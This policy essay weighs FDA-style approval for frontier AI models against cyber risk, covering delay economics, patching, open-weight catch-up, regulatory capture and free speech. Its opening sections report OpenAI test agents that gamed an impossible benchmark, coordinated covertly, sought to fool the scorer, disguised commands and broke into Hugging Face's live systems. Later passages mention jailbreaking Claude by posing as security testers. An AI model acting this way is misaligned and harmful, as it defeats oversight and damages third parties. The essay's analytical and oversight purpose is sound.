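A regulator that examines models just before release can also be too late. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploitable flaws, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

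Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw the agent had to use. The benchmark's designers had not realised this. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the AI agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes, or flags, that were supposed to prove a successful attack. They did not simply submit the flags, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scoring system. Around 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

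OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about earlier agents that were using the software store in a similar way, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

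OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that carried out most of the attack, so a regulator that reviews releases would never have seen it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on general release on 9 July after the government reviewed it. The version sold to customers had safeguards that the agents in the test lacked, so the attack does not show that the review was wrong. But the review concerned what customers might do with the model, and the more immediate danger came from OpenAI's own use of it.

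### Whether approval should cover internal use

Other powerful models may never reach the public either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of them was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and would only be used internally.

The FDA steps in before the first human trial, when a drug first puts people at risk. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator step in even earlier for AI, before training starts, under a scheme based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would describe the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expected and its security measures, and could start only after the regulator granted a "Training Authorization". During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements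 for release and on an experiment to check each one. The proposal lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the main difficulties.

Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would mostly judge the developer's precautions. That may be easier than judging a model. The failures at OpenAI in July included shared passwords, a poorly isolated software store and an alarm that did not lead anyone to stop the test. An experienced security inspector could have understood all three without being able to predict what the next model would do.

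Requiring approval for every internal version would make less sense. Researchers change models constantly, and they have to run a dangerous model to find out that it is dangerous. If they had to wait for permission each time, they would probably run fewer of the tests the regulator relies on. A licence for the company's testing facilities, more like a bank's licence than a drug approval, seems a better fit. It would come with inspections and rules on isolation and monitoring.

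Government testers need such rules too. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and was ready to resume most testing around 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident. If British law had required AISI's approval for new models, developers might have spent those months waiting, or AISI might have had to decide without its most informative tests.

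### What outsiders can see and forbid

An AI developer can test a model in secret on its own computers, whereas a drug company can hardly hide a large trial, because it needs hospitals, ethics panels and hundreds of patients.

The developer may not know everything that happened either. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some records. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January, which an honest report to a regulator in July could have left out. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

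METR had similar trouble at OpenAI. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of the commands they ran. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A regulator that could demand the records by law would have less reason to let this concern affect its report.

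The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. These steps would help a regulator whether or not it could block a release.

Development is easier to observe than testing. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying it could notice an undeclared training run. Altering an existing model takes far less computing power, so a regulator would find it much harder to detect someone removing an open-weight model's safeguards.

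A ban works well on a model that stays on its developer's servers, but does little about downloaded weights or developers in other countries. Theft is also a bigger concern than it is for drugs, because hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, while a model rejected for being too good at hacking would be very attractive to thieves.

### Staff, money and access

The British institute AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. That pace might be enough to review major launches. But if every update needed approval and ten developers each updated one model a month, the regulator would have to do 120 reviews a year.

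The British government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the body that became CAISI. By comparison, the FDA's annual budget is around $7 billion, and Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners across American government agencies. The Federal Reserve also receives hundreds or thousands of figures about each bank every quarter.

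These comparisons make the AI agencies look weaker than they are, since the FDA also oversees food and medical devices, and there are thousands of banks but only a few frontier developers. Even so, $10 million would pay for few investigations. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing in its investigation at OpenAI, which covered one week of events. Computing for twenty-five such investigations would use up the whole amount, leaving nothing for salaries. OpenAI supplied METR's computing free, which would be a poor arrangement for a regulator. Fees from developers could cover the cost, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA.

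CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements for access to the models it tests, and more money would not by itself change that. A veto over releases would give an AI regulator the same leverage as a drug regulator, which can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds its trial data.

### How much easier cyber-offence is to measure

Supporters of approval can reasonably reply that hacking is a poor example of a danger regulators cannot judge. Carpenter and Ezell worry most about the lack of established indicators for catastrophic risk. Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, but they can test its hacking ability by giving it a copy of a browser and seeing whether it breaks in. Mythos Preview also outperformed earlier models by far more than small errors in the tests could explain.

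The Hugging Face case shows that the score still needs checking. Failing an impossible task did not show that a model lacked skill. METR also understands that OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted the flags the agents had worked out, so a model could have passed without exploiting the intended flaw. Testers can fix both problems by removing broken tasks and rerunning each exploit on a clean machine.

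A regulator could show fairly convincingly that a model was dangerous, because one successful attack in testing proves that the model can carry it out. Showing that a model was safe would be much harder, because even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, and better scoring wouldn't change that. If a law required proof of safety, as drug law does, a strict regulator could refuse almost every frontier model, and a lenient one could approve almost any model by accepting a weak test.

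A regulator could more realistically judge whether a model was much better at attacks than models already available, and whether its safeguards would delay a skilled attacker for minutes or weeks. AISI and Epoch AI already make such comparisons. Their comparisons could have supported a decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April, but not an estimate of how many hospitals or banks a general release would have harmed.

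## Whether blocking a release prevents more harm than it causes

A cyber-capable model mainly endangers people other than its users, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patients who take it. Warning the model's users therefore does not protect the victims, which is a reason to control such a model more strictly than most drugs. The nearest parallel in medicine is antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people.

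But defenders can use the same capability. Keeping thalidomide off the market left no one less able to cope with the drug, but if a cyber-capable model is blocked, defenders will be without it when attackers get something similar elsewhere. A delay can still do lasting good if defenders spend it fixing software flaws, because the model will then be less dangerous when it comes out.

### An illustrative model of delay

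Suppose a regulator delays a model's general release by *d* months. Whether this does more good than harm depends on five quantities:

- ***h*:** the harm attackers would do each month with the model after a general release.
- ***b*:** the benefit defenders would get from it each month.
- ***r*:** the share of *b* that defenders keep through restricted access during the delay.
- ***L*:** the number of months until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.
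- ***P*:** the later harm that defenders avoid because of patches they make during the delay.

Net benefit of the delay = *h* × min(*d*, *L*) − (1 − *r*) × *b* × *d* + *P*

Here min(*d*, *L*) is the smaller of *d* and *L*. After *L* months the delay no longer prevents attacks, because attackers have an alternative, but defenders without access still miss the model's benefits.

Suppose *h* = 10, *b* = 8, *r* = 0.5, *L* = 4 and *P* = 0, in arbitrary units. A three-month delay prevents 30 units of harm and causes defenders 12 units of harm, for a net gain of 18. A 12-month delay prevents only 40 units and causes 48, for a net loss of 8. The best delay is four months, for a net gain of 24, and any delay longer than ten months causes more harm than it prevents. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

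| Values | 3-month delay | 12-month delay | Delay at which gains and losses cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +18 | −8 | 10 months |
| Attackers gain little (*h* = 3) | −3 | −36 | None, since every delay loses |
| No restricted access (*r* = 0) | +6 | −56 | 5 months |
| Restricted access works very well (*r* = 0.9) | +27.6 | +30.4 | 50 months |
| A comparable model arrives quickly (*L* = 1) | −2 | −38 | 2.5 months |
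| A comparable model arrives slowly (*L* = 7) | +18 | +22 | 17.5 months |
| Patches prevent later harm (*P* = 10) | +28 | +2 | 12.5 months |

Leaving patches aside, a delay is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds (1 − *r*)*b*, and *L* then determines how long it should last. Two people could agree that a model is dangerous but disagree about blocking it because one expects a rival in one month and the other expects one in seven months.

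The model simplifies a great deal. It treats *h* as a steady monthly average, although most of the harm might come from one unlikely catastrophe. *P* should grow with the length of the delay. The value of *h* has to reflect the release the developer proposes, with its safeguards, so it would be lower for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5 even though both use the same underlying model.

### What attackers have done so far

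Few publicly recorded attacks so far have been carried out mostly by AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a consultancy that sells cyber-defence services, mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, the Hugging Face break-in, and reported attacks in August 2026 by suspected Chinese actors on several government organisations in an Asian country. The Hugging Face case provides little evidence about *h*, since OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. The espionage campaign provides more, because it shows that a generally available model was useful to attackers despite its safeguards. The spies got Claude to help them by posing as security testers.

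Ordinary criminals may have less use for new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, says attackers use AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack. But he has seen little evidence that they use it to create zero-days, and he suspects they don't bother because flaws that are years old still work. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. A broader review, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI was already measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited.

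The number of known flaws has jumped. Each publicly catalogued flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, and KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) counts 100,222 of them in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

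Applied to the two totals, that steady percentage gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026, so attackers may still have had twice as many useful flaws to choose from in 2026. But a count of flaws doesn't measure damage, because one flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands. Many of these attacks also probably involved no AI.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI found. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported in July a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping researchers more than attackers. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, compared with about six at the usual rate. But defenders found those flaws and reported them to people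 who could fix them, so we can infer almost nothing from the figure about what criminals would have found with the same model. Anthropic's restrictions may partly explain why so few tried.

The strongest models may help attackers more than defenders. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. An attacker needs an exploit to break in, while a defender can usually fix a flaw without one. Exploits also help defenders, though less, by proving which flaws are serious.

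### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic reported that by late May, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, the project's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

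Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, the only part of the programme that outsiders can follow. The public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) showed the following on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
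| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck used a lower figure for the last stage, counting 217 flaws marked as fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure". On its count, maintainers had fixed 15 more flaws since early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compared the 217 fixed flaws with 4,866 others that maintainers had been told about.

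KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the disagreement. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw that has a released fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while the count of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed, but it is only 12% of the flaws reported. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

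Maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as they are reported. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to write patches. Many reported flaws also turn out to be less serious than they look. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers determined that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

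AI could help write the patches, but it isn't yet reliable enough to clear the backlog alone. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated flaws in a variety of ways. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The sample is small and unusually difficult, but flaws of this kind also matter most.

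The patching bottleneck both strengthens and weakens the argument for delay. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have, giving the model to thousands more bug-hunters would add little to their defence. The loss from restricting access, (1 − *r*)*b*, is then small, at least for open-source software. But slow patching also makes *P* low, because defenders waste much of the time that the delay gives them.

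Access to a good model does matter a lot to companies that fix their own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. But with a delay, these companies lose only the blocked model's advantage over the best one they can buy. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, which would put that advantage close to zero for this task. He also complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to judge its results.

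### From a published fix to a protected computer

A patch does nothing until people install it. Anthropic put the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw at two weeks, which is probably too optimistic, since the flaws that take longest had no patch yet and could hardly have been counted. Installation takes longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities. By these figures, it takes a little over two months to get from report to protection for the half of flaws fixed fastest, and longer for the rest.

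Attackers move sooner. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In November VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system that serves an estimated 200 million patients, and set up decoy servers running it. The first attacks came within 24 hours. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, counted more than 1,000 over the next 23 days.

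Attackers can even learn from a fix where the flaw is. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before Mozilla ships the update that contains it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from the victim. Patches made during a delay can therefore raise the danger for a few weeks before they lower it, and *P* is net of that temporary harm.

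The October 2026 emergency in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested this. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers rushed out fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

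This was a fairly good outcome, and it depended on researchers having capable models. If nobody had given them access, the flaws would have stayed in place for someone else to find. The episode supports early access for defenders more than general release, because a few expert teams were enough. Such disclosures also put emergency responders under strain, according to Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, and after a run of them people had begun to call the month "Black October". Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working.

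Many organisations could not have responded so quickly. Ferren notes that school districts and water treatment plants often fail at basic security, and that the federal government has cut the workforce that might have helped them. Delaying a release by a few months would do little to protect a water plant that hasn't installed last year's updates.

### How soon others catch up

Britain's AISI has the most direct evidence on *L*, because it measures how far open-weight models trail closed models on the same hacking tests. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks after four months but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on a full simulated attack.

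AISI warned that this result did not show how quickly open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. So there was some reason to hope that *L* would be longer for Mythos-class models.

The first open-weight model in Claude Mythos 5's class arrived about five months after Mythos 5, sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new test networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

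Moonshot deliberately sacrificed some of its model's hacking ability, even though no US regulator could have ordered it to. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress raised the score by several times as much as removing the material lowered it.

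Other estimates of the gap are both larger and smaller than AISI's. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, where GLM-5.3 is the best open model. The gaps are smaller on measures of general ability. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Open models seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, so the specialised tests are the better guide.

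Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for *L* at the end of 2026. With the other values in the example unchanged, the best delay would also be four to seven months, and a delay would start to do net harm somewhere between 10 and 17.5 months. *L* may depend on the delay itself. If foreign developers learn partly by distillation, they will catch up more slowly with a model whose answers they can't collect.

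The range assumes that every American developer has to wait. In April, only Anthropic was holding back, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month. When only one company waits, *L* is the time until its nearest competitor releases something similar, possibly with weaker safeguards, which can be just weeks. A delay required by law of all domestic developers would be more useful than a voluntary one of the same length.

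### Models outside the regulator's reach

Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that American firms would bear the burden of approval while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. He compares an approval requirement with restrictions on encryption, which do little to keep it from determined criminals. A US law could cover foreign companies that sell models in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad.

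Supporters of approval also can't count on open models being harder to use. In AISI's tests on its simulated corporate network, one long attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress. It also sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

Controlling only American open models wouldn't help much. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka calculates that Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the two models rank the same way in hacking ability, attackers could already download a more capable model, so refusing permission for Ergo wouldn't have limited them.

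Supporters can reply that a temporary lead is enough for defenders. Four months is longer than the roughly two months it typically takes to get from the report of a serious flaw to widespread protection. This argument is convincing for software like Firefox or Windows, which updates automatically and has paid engineers. It is weaker for volunteer projects, since seven months of Glasswing produced patches for only an eighth of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers. The value of a short lead depends on how much of the world's risk lies in each kind of software, which nobody has measured.

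The government could also try to lengthen the lead. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. If that doubled *L* from four months to eight, the break-even delay in the example would rise from 10 months to 20. But a company hoping for looser rules has a reason to exaggerate their effect, and chip controls cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

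An agreement with China would do more than chip controls if both sides kept it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China also has hospitals and banks to protect from criminals, so it has some interest in limiting publication of the most dangerous weights. The United States could hardly ask for such a limit while its own companies were free to publish weights that dangerous. There is no agreement yet, so it would be wishful to rely on one when estimating *L*.

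Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has some of the best AI engineers in the world and a rural hospital may have only one IT worker.

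### What else a delay would cost

The illustrative model counts only the benefits to defenders, but most people who use a frontier model aren't doing security work. Out of Control lists some of what a delayed model might have done, including reading medical scans, detecting fraud and speeding up drug discovery. It argues that delaying such a general tool could do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease. It also notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months before being replaced. A three-month delay would use up 20 to 30 percent of that time, whereas a new drug may stay useful for decades.

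If the public also loses 5 units of these benefits for each month of delay, the three-month delay in the example gains only 3 units instead of 18, and the 12-month delay loses 68 instead of 8. Castro fears much longer waits, citing safety reviews of new aircraft, which take the US aviation regulator five to nine years. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of a review that long, but the delays that officials imposed in 2026 lasted only weeks.

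The strongest reply is that a regulator doesn't have to block everything. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 redirected fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, so most users got nearly the full benefit while only selected defenders got the unrestricted version. If the same arrangement reduced the public's loss from 5 units a month to 0.25, the three-month delay in the example would gain about 17 units. The true gain would be somewhat lower because a few attackers would get past the safeguards. Even Out of Control, which opposes approval, calls it reasonable to give cyber defenders early access to powerful tools.

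Defenders who aren't selected for restricted access get less of the benefit. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that when Anthropic widened access in October, experts welcomed the faster discovery of flaws but still saw fixing them as the bottleneck. That suggests *r* was already fairly high for finding flaws by late 2026, when anyone with the right credentials could apply. It was probably much lower in April, when about 50 organisations had access.

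Blocking an AI model also becomes less useful over time, unlike blocking a drug. Thalidomide was just as dangerous after 46 other countries had approved it, so keeping it out of American pharmacies continued to protect American children. A regulator that had refused general release to Mythos Preview in April might have prevented serious harm over the summer. By mid-November, the same refusal would have prevented far less harm, because anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would still have kept Mythos Preview from defenders who had not qualified for access.

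## Whether the power to block would be captured or abused

The case for a short delay depends on officials choosing which models to delay based on how dangerous the models are. Officials might instead protect established companies from competition, or use the veto against a developer the president dislikes.

### Capture and barriers to entry

Much of the cost of applying for approval is the same however much a company expects to sell. Suppose the tests, documents and security measures cost $50 million per model. A developer that expects $10 billion in revenue from its model would spend 0.5% of that on approval, while a start-up that expects $100 million would spend half. Waiting also hurts the start-up more, because an established developer can keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

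An established company can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs. If approval costs each company $50 million, and this keeps out a competitor that would have taken $200 million of the established company's profits, the established company ends up $150 million better off. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Lyons sees the same incentive in AI. He accepts that Sam Altman's worries about safety were genuine when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but writes that the request surprised economists less than most people. He adds that licensing leaves companies fewer ways to compete, because designing for the same requirements makes their products more alike.

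Supporters of approval reply that a rule limited to a handful of the most capable models would not reach start-ups. Anyone who can afford to train a frontier model from scratch can probably afford $50 million for approval. California's law already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This argument is strong for companies that train their own models, but weaker for a small firm that takes a capable open-weight model and trains it further for security work. Such a firm might spend only a few million dollars and still produce a model above a cyber threshold.

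A fixed threshold would also cover more developers over time. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If that much computing costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $3 million in five years, and a law written for the largest companies will cover small ones too. A fixed threshold for hacking ability would have the same effect as cheaper models became good enough to cross it. A law could instead cover only the best few models at any time, but then a model would no longer be covered once better ones appeared, even if it could still do as much damage as before.

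Legislators can correct drift, though slowly. In 2010 Congress put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Medium-sized banks could lobby for that change, but AI companies that never started because of a licensing rule could not lobby against it.

Capture can make a regulator too lenient as well as too strict. Officials who depend on developers for information, computing power and perhaps their next jobs may come to see a model much as its developer does. They could then approve a dangerous model from a familiar company while asking a newcomer for more tests. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June executive order directed officials to design the review framework with AI developers and mentioned no other group.

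Tillipman would reduce the risk by having CAISI publish common test methods and accredited outside testers apply them, so that no single institution controlled early access to every model. But testers that a developer chooses and pays have a reason to please it, as credit-rating agencies showed before the 2008 financial crisis. The regulator would probably have to assign the testers itself.

### Political retaliation

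Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that an approval body would probably punish companies the government disliked. He cites the FDA as a precedent for political interference in reviews. In 2011, for example, the FDA was ready to allow the sale of the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step to people of any age without a prescription, but the health secretary overruled the agency. A federal judge found in 2013 that her decision was politically motivated and had no scientific justification. Castro also expects an approval requirement to politicise AI, and notes that even the much narrower government review of books by former security officials has caused years of disputes over delays.

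Londoño thinks the informal control that the White House used in June may be worse than an "FDA for AI". He argues that an agency under a statute has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back. He still opposes FDA-style approval and wants Congress to write a regime limited to significant risks. But officials used other powers in 2026, which undermines the common argument against approval that companies are safe from political interference as long as nobody creates an approval body.

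The best evidence about retaliation comes from a dispute that began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on 26 February its chief executive publicly refused. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do business with it.

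On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In it, the official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Hegseth had also threatened to invoke a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

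The ruling is strong evidence that senior officials were willing to use a national security power against a developer because of what it said. It is weaker evidence about how an approval agency would behave, because Hegseth acted under a law on military purchasing, no technical body had to examine a model first, and Anthropic could still sell to the public. The case also can't establish why the Commerce Department forced two of the company's models offline in June. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that David Sacks denied any connection between that action and the earlier dispute. He said the aim was to keep people from a "cyber weapon". Amazon's jailbreak report had given officials a separate reason to worry.

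Supporters of approval can point out that this retaliation happened without an approval law. But a veto would be easier to abuse quietly. Lin could infer the officials' motives partly because Trump and Hegseth had announced them on social media. Under an approval law, an official who wanted to hurt a developer would only have to ask for another test, which would look like ordinary caution. AI models become obsolete so quickly that a few extra months of testing would be a heavy punishment.

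### Concentration of access

Even officials with no grudges could limit the strongest models to a small group of users. Just Security warns that the June order could allow this. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify when early access ends, so once the NSA has designated a model under its secret criteria, the government and the developer could agree never to release it more widely. Leading developers might welcome this because it would give them official backing and make it harder for competitors to catch up. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners.

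The order is voluntary, so developers can refuse such an arrangement. They have a strong commercial reason to do so, because a general-purpose model can earn far more from millions of users than from a few partners. The argument fits specialised cyber models such as GPT-6 Cyber better, since only selected customers can use them.

The NSA's role makes the concern more serious. Besides helping to protect American computer systems, the agency breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from flaws nobody else has found. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring, the NSA was using the model itself and had an interest in protecting that use. The FDA has no comparable use for a drug it keeps off the market.

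Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of the public standard and have the NSA contribute its secret threat information in a confidential annex. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but access to the most powerful models would still be concentrated. Hardly anyone gets to use a drug that the FDA refuses, whereas a developer can keep using an AI model in-house after a regulator refuses its general release, and the government can use it too if the developer agrees. Restricting a powerful model always leaves a few organisations with something that others lack, whether a regulator or the developer restricts it.

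### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a trial judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information.

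A licence requirement can also be a prior restraint on speech, but courts accept some licensing systems. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that courts would probably uphold one for AI models if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Some of these conditions come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for approving films.

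The last of those conditions conflicts with drug law, which requires a company to prove that its product is safe. But it may suit hacking tests well, because they can prove danger much more easily than safety.

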